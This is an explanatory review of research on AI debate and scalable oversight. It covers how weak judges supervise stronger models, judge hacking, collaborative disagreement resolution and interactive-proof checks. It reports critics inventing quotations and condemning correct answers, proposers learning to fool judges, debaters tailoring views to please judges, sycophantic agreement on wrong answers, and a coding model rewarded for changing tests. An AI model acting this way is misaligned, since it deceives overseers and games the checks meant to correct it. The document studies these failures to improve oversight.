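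The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic sometimes dominated the game, using bold type and emphatic language, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

The limit can also keep out a good objection. A critic can easily tell the manager in 150 words that page 19 assumes two requests never coincide, but it may not have room to explain a mistake that depends on how three distant pages fit together. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, and they also think critics will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them.

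Some debates worked as intended. In one, the proposer showed that a quantity couldn't be smaller than about 3.62 and then assumed it could equal that number. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that an equation needing three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge worked through the equation and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

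But telling the critic to be honest didn't keep it honest. Its usual instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like critics told to make the strongest case against the solution. Both kinds of critic received more reward when the proposer lost, and this shaped their behavior more than their instructions did.

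Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with one from Lennie Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier competition mathematics at about the same time. The debaters were versions of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training with debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than training with the judge alone, but less than training on checked answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

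The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, some first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Yet the proposer kept improving, because training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another, and a correct solution only had to do better than the wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones (invented figures), the proposer would still gain from solving problems correctly.

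The experiments differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used problems their model could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave it room to improve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, changed all of the model's parameters during training, and gave critics much less space. The limit on critics may matter as much as any other difference, since Kenton and colleagues' own critics came to dominate when they could write freely.

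The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, debate improved the proposer's answers, and critics with enough space learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues' evidence for the improvement is weaker, because they showed a single run of each method and spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than those for the judge alone.

### When a critic gives the judge something useful

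*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains why rejecting a correct answer may do less harm than accepting a wrong one. The first mistake denies the model a reward it deserved, while the second makes the model more likely to repeat bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues worry that the damage can spread. For example, a coding model that is rewarded often enough for changing the tests its program has to pass may learn to disregard what users intend on other tasks.

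Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately a weaker judge labelled a stronger model's answers, first when the model defended its own answer and then when a critic also commented. They didn't train any models. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone by each | Change with a critic |
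|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be chance. A stronger debater was not enough to help the judge. The gap in solving ability between the models is almost the same in the first two rows, but only the first judge benefited.

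The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic, summarizing the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critic's advantage was hard to separate from the overall ability of the models.

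The manager could test for both conditions before paying for a rival model. She would need old analyses whose errors she now knows, and could compare how well she and the rival each tell the sound analyses from the faulty ones. She could also check whether she still reads the code after the rival has given an opinion, or just takes its word.

Even a critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones may have trouble persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with checked answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts varied too much to learn from or were too hard to change.

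Part of the difficulty comes from judging only the final answer. A critic may expose a bad step in a solution whose answer is still right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict. Debate is then less efficient than it is in theory, where finding one false step is enough to decide.

### Does the rival need training?

A critic that follows instructions takes much less compute than one trained alongside the proposer. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether training the critic was worthwhile, using a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each question, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker model scored every solution-critique pair, and the researchers calculated what would happen if the proposer or the critic produced its most successful texts more often.

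The method, called best-of-$n$, imagines drawing $n$ solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If there are $N$ solutions and we rank them from the lowest score to the highest, the chance of choosing the one with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% under random choice. Increasing $n$ pushes the proposer harder towards whatever the judge rates highly, much as more training would.

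On programming questions, optimizing the proposer for answers the judge preferred made its answers less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Letting the proposer rebut the critic further improved accuracy on programming questions and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Optimizing the critic as well did not measurably change the proposer's accuracy.

*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) also found no clear benefit from competition. It compared legal reasoning with and without the competitive part of self-play. In blinded comparisons, the competitive version won 28 times, lost 29 and tied 9. With so few comparisons, its true chance of winning when there is no tie could be anywhere from about 37% to 62%, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

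Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic had to learn along with the proposer. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. One possible explanation for the difference is that choosing among 50 solutions can find only what a model was already fairly likely to write. During a long training run, a model can learn a trick that would almost never appear in 50 attempts, and a fixed critic may be unable to rebut it.

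Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may begin to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained critic. Its main experiments covered just 28 questions, and its debaters couldn't reason privately before they wrote. Critics often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

These results help separate the benefit of a second opinion from the benefit of rivalry. A critic that follows instructions gives the judge a second opinion without having been trained to win. If that is enough, developers can avoid much of the training that debate requires, and the critic won't grow more skilled at fooling the judge. But fixed critics failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that such a critic may stop being enough as training continues.

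### How good the judge has to be

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. Its accuracy fell most when it worked alone, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also answer the critic. With that extra round, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

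So the debaters' work made up for some of the judge's weakness, even though they argued badly. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of various faults. The judge focused more on the mathematics than it had after a critique alone. With the normal judge, the extra round didn't help.

A judge may also need a minimum level of skill to use debate at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics to their earlier comparison and concluded that debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This is compatible with the weakened judge's improvement, since that judge was a fairly capable model deprived of time to think. Another round of debate may make up for a judge's shortage of time, but it won't help a judge that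 can't understand the arguments.

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. If hacking depends on the size of that gap, a judge that never improves will become easier to fool as models get better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tests whether the judge's own quality matters more. Wang trained two small models on school arithmetic problems with several judges and no debate. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which could solve 33% of the test problems before training.

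| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Even an answer with an obvious error could get past a judge. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger of the two trained models worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge in the table accepted the answer.

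When Wang trained the larger model on checked answers, its accuracy rose by about five points. None of the judges clearly improved either model. But checked answers didn't clearly improve the smaller model either, so the judges weren't the only reason it failed to improve.

To separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and model, Wang compared the smaller model under the 3B judge with the larger model under the 7B judge. The smaller model fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner, even though the 3B judge had the greater lead over the model it supervised. If the gap determined the timing, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges were also less badly fooled by the end, but Wang says 12 are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

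His results don't contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, because almost all of his judges were stronger than the models they supervised. The one smaller judge could solve about as many problems as its model, and the results with it were inconclusive. Teaching human judges to avoid common mistakes would keep helping as models improve if the judges' own quality matters most, but it would help less with each new model if the gap in ability between judge and model matters most.

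### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Debate can train honest models only if honesty is usually the easier way to win. To test this, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training, it tried to, but it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions.

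It was evidently easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. However, this also happened with the judge alone, and that proposer later learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test, because a model following a prompt is easier to change than one that has learned to deceive.

The same question arises when debaters argue about values, which lack the correct answers that mathematics has. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked each model for its view five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. The models then debated these before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

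All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they appeared to believe. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' views. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of who defended it. A debater arguing for its own view could then have won because the judge already agreed, and the win would not be evidence that honest arguments are more convincing.

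Other results from the study fit the hopeful interpretation less well. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated the ones that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often gave up their own view and took the one they expected the judge to like. They had not been trained to win debates, and rewards for winning could make this more common.

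In debates where the sides took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second. The critics in the training experiments had the same advantage, except where the proposer could reply last. Developers can remove this advantage by having both sides write at the same time, but the main reason for having a critic is to respond to the latest version of the argument, and then the critic can't do that.

### What the people do

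After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They don't mind if the critic lies during training, as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. People write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when something goes wrong.

They give this role to people because there are too many debates for anyone to read. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step. If a person took three minutes to judge each one, 100 steps would take 2,560 hours, well over a working year. The computing for such a run cost about $250. In other tasks, a single attempt by an AI agent can be millions of tokens long, too long for a person to read even once.

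Auditing takes less human time than judging every answer, but auditors need some way to tell when the rules aren't working. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, which let them discover that long critiques were ruining the proposer's accuracy. For summaries, research plans or trade-offs between values, which have no answer key, they suggest checking the results with a stronger model that takes no part in training. Its verdicts could reveal when a weaker judge was being fooled, but not a mistake that both models make.

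## Two models that work out their disagreement together

Critics that developers reward for winning can learn to condemn correct solutions along with wrong ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the contest in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In their method, called disagreement resolution, two models that have given different answers try to work out together which one is right, and a weaker judge then makes the final decision. They took the idea from human mediation, in which a third party helps two sides agree instead of ruling for one of them.

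### How the models settle a disagreement

Each model first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning in a few steps. If the answers differ, each reads the other's explanation. Each model then lists the points where they conflict and states which of them has the stronger argument on each point. After that, it keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The models stop when they agree, or after five turns. The judge sees their final positions and may overrule an agreement.

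Listing the conflicts should lead the models to the crux, which is the premise, step or subquestion that their disagreement depends on. Two models might disagree about the payment software only because one assumes that two requests never arrive together. Once they notice this, they can concentrate on page 19. In a debate, a model can also point its rival to page 19, but the rival has to keep defending its position, whereas here it can admit the mistake.

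Jiang and colleagues used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The models can therefore agree on the right answer, agree on the wrong one (the agreement trap), or still disagree after five turns.

### Why a weak judge might prefer cooperation

In a debate neither model can switch, so the judge always has to choose between them. Let $q$ be her chance of choosing correctly, $T$ the chance that cooperating models agree on the right answer, and $D$ the chance that they never agree. If she accepts every agreement, she is right with probability $q$ after a debate and

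$$T+qD$$

after cooperation. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 65% of the time, agree on the wrong one 30% of the time, and otherwise stay divided. A judge who can only guess would be right 67.5% of the time with cooperation and 50% with debate. A judge who picks the right side of a debate 80% of the time would fall to 69% with cooperation. In general, cooperation is better when the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices would be.

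Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation is at least as good as debate for a sufficiently weak judge if both models are "reasonably calibrated". They measure this by $\beta$, the average of $(p-o)^2$, which is half the Brier score from the forecasting tournament. Here $p$ is a model's confidence in its answer, and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Whenever a model is wrong but at least 50% confident, it adds at least 1/4 to the average, so it can be wrong at most $4\beta$ of the time. The chance that at least one of two such models is wrong is at most $8\beta$, which gives

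$$T\ge 1-8\beta.$$

This guarantees better results than a coin toss only if $\beta$ is below 1/16.

That is a much stronger condition than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its $\beta$ is 0.24, and we learn nothing from the guarantee. In effect, the theorem requires models that are usually right and confident in their answers. The paper's formal definition is also flawed. It makes $p$ the model's confidence in the *correct* answer, so a model certain of the wrong answer would get a perfect score. The proof works if $p$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, which is what the experiments measured.

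The models in the experiments were far from meeting the condition. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75%, so even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have scored exactly 1/16. Averaged over all their turns, the four models scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as always answering 50%. So the theorem can't explain how well cooperation worked, and the case for cooperation depends on the experimental results.

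### Results on 620 disputed questions

The questions came from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. One pair of models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each model defended the answer it had given on its own, rather than a side the researchers had assigned. Jiang and colleagues also tested two independent advisers, each of which argued for five turns without seeing the other's arguments.

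| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Both judges worked on the same questions, so the 12 comparisons weren't independent.

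Cooperation's 13-point lead over debate partly reflects how badly debate did. In seven of the 12 combinations, judges were right less than half the time after a debate, which is worse than choosing between the two models' answers at random. Cooperation had a smaller average lead over the independent advisers, five points, and all of it came from GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when the models never talked to each other.

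Always taking the stronger model's answer would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, without a conversation or a judge. This requires knowing which model is stronger, but checking the answers to about 20 disagreements would correctly identify it roughly nine times in ten. This is selection again, and here it did slightly better than cooperation with very little work.

Jiang and colleagues offer a reasonable defence based on a further test, in which they removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time. Always trusting the same model would then score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, cooperation scored 59% and debate 42%, so cooperation added something beyond deference to the stronger model. But the benefit was uneven. GLM and Kimi scored at least 75% on GPQA, while GPT-4o and Claude scored only about 35% on Humanity's Last Exam, where talking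 usually led them to the wrong answer.

All these figures leave out questions on which both models started with the wrong answer. If they make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve.

### A judge who hardly judges

The models reached agreement on 607 questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was free to overrule them but accepted the agreed answer on 605, so in practice the two models decided these questions. The judge's overall accuracy implies that at least 215 of the 607 agreements, more than a third, were wrong.

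Cooperation saves the manager time if she accepts every agreement the models reach. In this experiment, she would then need to study only the 12 questions out of 619 on which the models still disagreed. But she would be relying on the models, rather than her own judgment, to find the right crux and settle it correctly. Checking their agreements herself would use up much of the time she had saved. It might also be harder than judging a debate, because when the models agreed on a wrong answer, both would give her reasons to believe it.

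Judges who can follow an argument have more to lose when the advisers cooperate. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as the advisers and compared three judges, ranked by how well they answered each set of questions alone. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with cooperation than with debate, while the other two scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. These differences are small and come from one pair of models, but they fit the formula, in which a judge with a higher $q$ gains more from debate.

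Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. They say that a dishonest model would leave debate and cooperation "similarly vulnerable", but they didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt it. In a debate, the honest model can't give up its position, so the judge will at least hear an objection. But when the models cooperate, the dishonest one can talk its partner out of the objection, and the judge then sees only that they agree.

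They also didn't train any models with the method. If developers rewarded both models whenever this judge accepted their answer, the models could earn nearly the maximum reward by agreeing on any answer, which would be judge hacking without any need to persuade the judge. Rewarding the models for agreeing on the right answer would avoid this but requires checked answers.

### How a pair falls into the agreement trap

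One question used a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and asked which of several numbers was the correct intermediate result. Claude answered 3/7, because $(3+3/7)\times 7=24$. GPT-4o answered 6, apparently because $3+3=6$, though it reached 24 with $3\times 7+3$, which leaves one 7 unused.

In the first turn, each model adopted the other's answer, and Claude dismissed its own correct solution, which gave 3/7, as "overly complex". In the second turn, both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, while Claude kept that answer and pointed out the unused seven. The judge accepted their shared answer.

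The two models could easily have agreed on the wrong answer. If Claude had kept 6 in the second turn, when GPT-4o returned to it, the conversation would have ended. The judge had also answered 6 when working alone, so it would have had little reason to object. In a debate on the same question, Claude had to keep defending 3/7. It told the judge about the unused seven, and the judge chose correctly.

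Whether such a pair usually reaches the truth depends on which answers the models give up. Suppose a model abandons a right answer with probability $a$ in each turn and a wrong answer with probability $b$. The pair agrees on the truth when the model that is right stays and the other moves, and falls into the trap when the reverse happens. If both models behave alike and have enough turns, the share of agreements that are right is

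$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+a(1-b)}.$$

With $a=30\%$ and $b=50\%$, 70% of agreements are right. If the models abandon right and wrong answers equally often, 50% are right, however carefully the models seem to discuss the question. We can estimate both probabilities from Jiang and colleagues' counts of what each model did.

| Model | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
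| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always adopted the other model's answer, whether or not its own was right. GLM and Kimi, the pair that benefited most from cooperation, gave up wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Before relying on two models, the manager could use old questions with checked answers to measure how often each model gives up right and wrong answers. She would learn more from this than from the models' stated confidence. GLM's scores suggest that it reported high confidence more than 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

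Models also agree on wrong answers in other experiments. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tracked 1,963 questions on which models initially disagreed. By the third round, the models had unanimously settled on a wrong answer to 469 of them (24%). In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and later became unanimous chose the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Unanimous wrong answers also came most often from that majority. A group's agreement may therefore show little more than how its members would have voted before they talked.

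*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) attributes much of the problem to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with others to please them. The models often echoed one another without giving reasons. To counter this, Jiang and colleagues told a model to resist agreement unless the evidence supported it. In another test, they told it to seek agreement. Neither instruction changed accuracy on GPQA by as much as one percentage point.

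### Showing the judge what remains in dispute

Cooperating models don't have to agree. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that seeking agreement throws away some of the most useful information. If one model notices a real error but can't convince the other, the judge should still hear about it.

In the collaborative version, each model defends its answer but tries to help the judge reach the truth. It adds evidence that the other model missed, accepts the other's valid points, names a likely weakness in its own argument and states its confidence. Software checks its quotations. The judge reads the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreements.

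Chen and colleagues tested the method on error detection, where the models decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. The test used 420 answers from three kinds of task. The table gives average scores over ten runs. In each row, the first model also served as the judge.

| Models | Stronger model alone | Competitive debate | Seeking agreement | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
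| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The collaborative method came first among the three kinds of discussion in every row, although in the third row GPT-4o-mini did better alone. But the score is a poor guide to whether the models can tell good answers from bad ones. It is the F2 score,

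$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged answers that really contain errors and $R$ is the share of all errors that the models flag. It gives extra weight to $R$, and about 62% of the answers contained errors. A program that flagged every answer without reading it would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. The collaborative method may have scored well partly because it made the judge readier to report an error.

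The transcripts provide better evidence. When an independent rater checked individual claims on disputed answers, the collaborative discussions had the largest share of supported claims, and the competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted ones. In the competitive debates, models invented requirements and made overconfident claims. When the models sought agreement, they tended to repeat each other.

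Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that ranks collaboration first and competition last, but much of that ranking follows from their assumptions. They assume the worst stable outcome for competition, in which the judge learns nothing from the debaters' statements, and the best stable outcome for collaboration. They also assume that collaborating models have the goal of giving the judge useful information. They acknowledge that competitive debates can be informative and claim only that they aren't guaranteed to be.

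Collaboration works best between models that make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect judge, who sided with whichever model was right, would make 18–77% fewer errors than the better model in each pair. When they used two copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaboration scored about one point lower than a single copy. This gives the manager a reason to choose models from different companies and to ask what they still dispute as well as what they concluded. Collaboration wouldn't catch mistakes the models share, because the method skips the discussion when their first answers match.

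### What a person can check for herself

The manager could instead question a single model and accept its claim only after she has made enough checks herself. Zhang and colleagues treat this kind of dialogue as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a limited verifier tests the claims of a much more powerful prover. Their guarantee against accepting a false claim holds even if the model is dishonest. It depends on two error rates for the human's checks.

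The first is the chance that a false claim passes a check even when the person carries it out correctly. Zhang and colleagues call the upper limit on this chance $q$ (a different quantity from the $q$ used above for a judge's accuracy). The second is the chance that the person makes a mistake while checking, which is at most $1-c$ if she performs each check correctly with probability at least $c$. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes one check to

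$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim.

Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim half the time, and the manager performs 95% of checks correctly. Then $\bar q$ is 0.525, and she needs five passed checks to bring the risk below 5%. If she is tired and performs only 80% of checks correctly, she needs six, and her chance of performing all six correctly is only 26%.

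Checking one of the thirty pages at random gives much weaker evidence. Even if each check were 95% reliable, the manager would need the analysis to pass 94 checks, because she might draw the same page more than once. A correct analysis would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

A crux would save her nearly all that work by sending her straight to page 19. But Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model behaves. If the models choose the page, they may send her to a sound one, and she learns little when it passes. Zhang and colleagues let the person follow promising leads in some rounds if she also makes random checks at a known rate. Those random checks keep the guarantee valid but use up the time the crux was supposed to save.

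Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two tables of numbers with the same total effort. The person can either do the full multiplication or run five quick random tests. The limits are a 5% risk of accepting a wrong result and a 10% risk of rejecting a right one. The quick tests meet both, at about 3% and 9%. The full multiplication exceeds the first limit, with a 6% risk of accepting a wrong result, because the person may make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both limits too.

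Zhang and colleagues tested the dialogue only with models in both roles, so they did not measure how often people make mistakes. An organization could estimate its reviewers' error rate by giving them checks with known answers. The checks would have to include mistakes that a model had tried to hide, because the guarantee requires the reviewer to remain reliable when the model is trying to mislead her.
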